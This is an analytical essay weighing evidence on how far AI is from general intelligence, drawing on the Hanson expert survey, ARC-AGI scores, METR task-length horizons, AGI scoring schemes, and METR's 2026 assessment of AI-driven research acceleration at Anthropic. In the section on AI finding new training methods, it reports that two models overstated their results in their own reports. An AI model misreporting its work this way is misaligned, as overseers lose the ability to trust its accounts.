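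The result depends heavily on the assumption that progress continues at a constant speed. If a field took twenty years to cover the first 5 per cent and its speed then doubled every five years, the remaining 95 per cent would take about 29 years instead of 380. AI Impacts also assumes that AI reaches human level when the median subfield does, though an important subfield might not exist yet.

Hanson's experts disagreed even about what counted as human level. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz told him that programs for constraint satisfaction, which find values that meet a list of conditions, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, put progress toward human level at 10 per cent. They were presumably thinking of different abilities.

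AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers by subfield. Four of them are fairly easy to compare with AI in 2026:

| Subfield | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Implied wait from that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 years |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 years |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 years |
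| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 years |

The estimates were most clearly wrong about language. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Judges considered 27 per cent of the sentences true and 8 per cent relevant to what was happening. Current models can describe videos, translate and discuss nearly any subject, only 13 years into the eighty years Cardie estimated.

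The estimate of two thousand years for grasping also looks far too long. In a test that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, though this is a small part of what hands can do.

The evidence on teaching is less clear. Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks with an AI tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by more than a typical year's progress, but Liu and colleagues found in October 2026 that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at a US university.

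The timing of the survey explains a lot of this. None of the 2012 respondents had noticed any acceleration. Four later respondents had, and three of them said it had begun within the last five years or less, which is roughly when deep learning took off. The early answers described the field just before it sped up, and the extrapolation assumed that the earlier pace would continue for centuries.

These comparisons support the claim that AI systems do more of what people can do, but they are weaker evidence about how many conceptual problems remain. Murray Shanahan's estimate of 10 per cent, for instance, was for knowledge representation, where researchers wanted to write down what people know in a form that programs could reason with. Language models hold a great deal of knowledge without anyone having had to work out how to write it down. That counts as solving the problem only if AGI doesn't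 need the kind of representation those researchers wanted.

### Puzzles and games with unfamiliar rules

Chollet's ARC puzzles test something close to analogical reasoning, Mitchell's subject. On ARC-AGI-2, the second generation of the puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests.

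ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. At launch, people could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 77 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle had hardly carried over to another.

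Eight months later, with the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent. The setup is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes back the model's moves and controls what information stays available to it. Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The 30-point difference has two plausible explanations. Astra may have had the ability all along but been unable to use it with the standard software, or the people who adapted the software may have supplied part of the solution. A gain from an adaptation that would help with any long task, such as a better way to keep notes, is stronger evidence of the model's generality than a gain from one that helps only with these games.

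A sceptic can explain the rise in scores without general intelligence. Once a test is public, developers know its format and can have a model practise on thousands of similar games. A high score then reflects practice, which Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to discount. The sceptic would therefore expect scores to fall back to almost nothing on the next new format, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

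But developers are also reaching high scores on new formats faster. After publication, the first ARC puzzles took about five years to reach o3's breakthrough, ARC-AGI-2 took about twenty months to reach 95.8 per cent, and ARC-AGI-3 took eight months to reach 79 per cent. Developers can therefore get systems to do whatever can be turned into a test sooner. This doesn't show that a single trained model adapts better, because people built new models in between. Scores from the day a new version of the test comes out, before developers can prepare for it, would be better evidence of that.

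### The length of task that AI can finish

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve of this kind:

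P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long a person takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and k is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task.

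The horizon has grown faster and faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at seven months from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Within weeks, a new Claude model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, as she acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

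*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take about another 20 months.

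The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. In the January version of the test, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The 12-hour figure for the Claude model had a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current rate, a 2.3-fold error equals only about four months of progress.

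Converting a horizon into a distance from AGI is harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. So a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show that ability is growing steadily, or how much is left to gain.

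*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. Earlier in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because a single model had impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

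### Work that is hard to check

METR's usual tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. These same properties make a task suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it had found might not extend to work harder to verify. METR's November update tested this with tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced nothing METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

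Those results are evidence against a broad reading of the work-week figure. They don't show that models can't acquire judgement, because nobody has tracked these tasks long enough to know how fast models are improving at them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap in ordinary work is enormous. He extrapolated METR's measurements to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own research work and 177 times Google's, which would make those horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

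Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation. If METR's work-week figure is for 50 per cent reliability, like its usual headline numbers, and k is about 0.8, then the formula gives 80 per cent success on tasks of about 7 hours:

t = 40 × (1/4)^(1/0.8) ≈ 7

That would be 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times, still a very large gap. Some tasks in a company's records may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses.

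Background knowledge probably explains some of the rest. METR compares AI with a new employee or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, whereas most real work draws on months of earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

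So task length is good evidence that AI can do more of the work people do, mainly where the work is well specified and easy to check, but much weaker evidence about the rest of what AGI requires.

### Scoring AI against a definition

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI with the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They tried to test the whole range of human thinking by using an established theory from psychology to divide it into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

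The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the totals. Between the two models, the mathematics score rose from 4 to the full 10 points and the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7, but the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at 0. The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, so by Hanson's calculation the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and AI would reach 100 per cent in early 2029. That assumes that memory storage, which had not improved at all, will soon start to improve.

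Adding up the points lets a gain in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. A person who forgot everything at the end of each day could score 90 per cent and still be unable to do most jobs. Multiplying the ten scores would be much stricter, since a single zero would make the total zero. Later in 2025, Fares Fourati proposed a compromise that averages over a range of lenient and strict formulas, and put GPT-5 at about 24 per cent. Neither this score nor the 57 per cent from adding is the true distance covered. The two differ because adding treats abilities as substitutes, while Fourati's method mostly treats them as needed together.

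I think the stricter approach is closer to what people mean by general intelligence, at least for long-term memory. Learning on the job takes more than looking things up. An employee who has spent two years on a project knows which approaches have already failed, whom to ask and when to ignore the instructions, while a model with fixed weights has only its notes. METR designed its tasks to avoid this problem by giving neither the people nor the agents any history with the project.

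Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skill because their definition covers thinking. The definition of AGI as nearly all intellectual work also excludes it, so poor robot control wouldn't by itself count against AGI. But physical skill matters if AGI is to replace human labour in general, as many people expect. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid, the best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is fairly good evidence of transfer because the models were not built to control humanoids, though a person would find most household movements trivial.

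### Whether AI can find new methods

If AI could discover better training methods by itself, it might supply whatever deep learning still lacks. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested this ability by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models claimed more in their reports than their results supported. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

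This is more relevant to the conceptual problems than another high benchmark score would be, but it covers only one method and a few models, none of them the companies' unreleased ones. The 2026 mathematics results show that AI can find ideas that experts had missed for decades. But a mathematician or a proof checker can tell whether a proof works, whereas a training method that looks good in small experiments may fail in a large run. Each attempt to find out takes time and computing power.

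An AI that fails this test can still speed up research by writing the code and running the experiments while people choose the direction.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much this was happening at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of calculation gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

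METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Yet AI systems had not carried out any major, high-impact training task on their own.

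The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to combine it.

The public graph also allows a less dramatic interpretation. Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos, a new and larger family of models, and if that was a one-off gain from size, the underlying pace might not have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this view was defensible for the public models, but that the unreleased models METR added to the graph rule it out. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in a LessWrong comment in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed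 by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but more of the past year's gain would come from a bigger model.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that even a twofold speed-up in progress implies that researchers are getting much more done. For example, suppose that larger training runs and better methods each used to add one unit of progress a year. If training runs keep growing at the same rate, doubling the total from two units to four requires methods to add three units a year, which means improving three times as fast as before.

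Researchers need both labour and compute to find better methods, since they have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that progress is proportional to

√(labour × compute for experiments)

Cotra uses a range of two to three times the progress, which requires four to nine times the labour with the same compute. Cotra then raises the labour figure to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff gave informal estimates as high as 12, but METR gave these little weight because the staff had not thought about them for long.

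The result depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows as the square root of labour. If experiments were twice as important as labour, progress would grow only as the cube root, and the same speed-up would need 8 to 27 times as much labour. That would be hard to believe, so either labour is at least as important as Cotra assumes or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

Faster research could lead to better AI, which would speed up research again. Davidson distinguishes this feedback loop from the more modest claim that AI will soon automate AI research. He considers METR's report strong evidence for the modest claim but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The speed-up so far rules out the view that extra labour can't help much because compute for experiments is scarce, but the scarcity could still become a serious obstacle later. If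 some important methods only prove useful in larger training runs, researchers can't find them faster than the runs grow.

### How long forecasters expect to wait

METR's report changed forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI is already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before the report, even the most bullish of them saw only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

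Others had moved in the same direction for different reasons. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, in large part because of its progress in mathematics. Ege Erdil, who worked on the ImageNet study of algorithmic progress, remains more cautious. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

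| Forecaster | What AI would do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Surpass every human expert after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Automate work fully | Median of 2040 |

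The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still take many years to automate building sites and hospitals. But forecasters also disagree about the same milestone. Erdil gives AI a lower chance of surpassing every expert than Lifland and colleagues do, even though Erdil allows an extra year.

Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all draw on the same METR report, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. The report's most important evidence was not public, so their agreement mostly shows how much they trust METR. Patel's reason is more independent, but it is about mathematics, which is unusually easy to check, so it can't tell us much about how soon AI will match the best experts in a field where checking is hard.

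The AI Futures Project's record suggests some caution about dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Cotra had been too conservative about task length, so well-informed forecasters can err in either direction.

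Hanson's respondents extrapolated from twenty years of slow progress just before it sped up. The forecasts of November 2026 extrapolate from an acceleration that is about a year old and whose cause is uncertain. If AI's help with research keeps growing, the expected wait is a few years or less, even if some conceptual problems remain, because AI would help solve them. If the acceleration came largely from a jump in model size, or from gains limited to tasks a program can score, Erdil's longer wait is more plausible.
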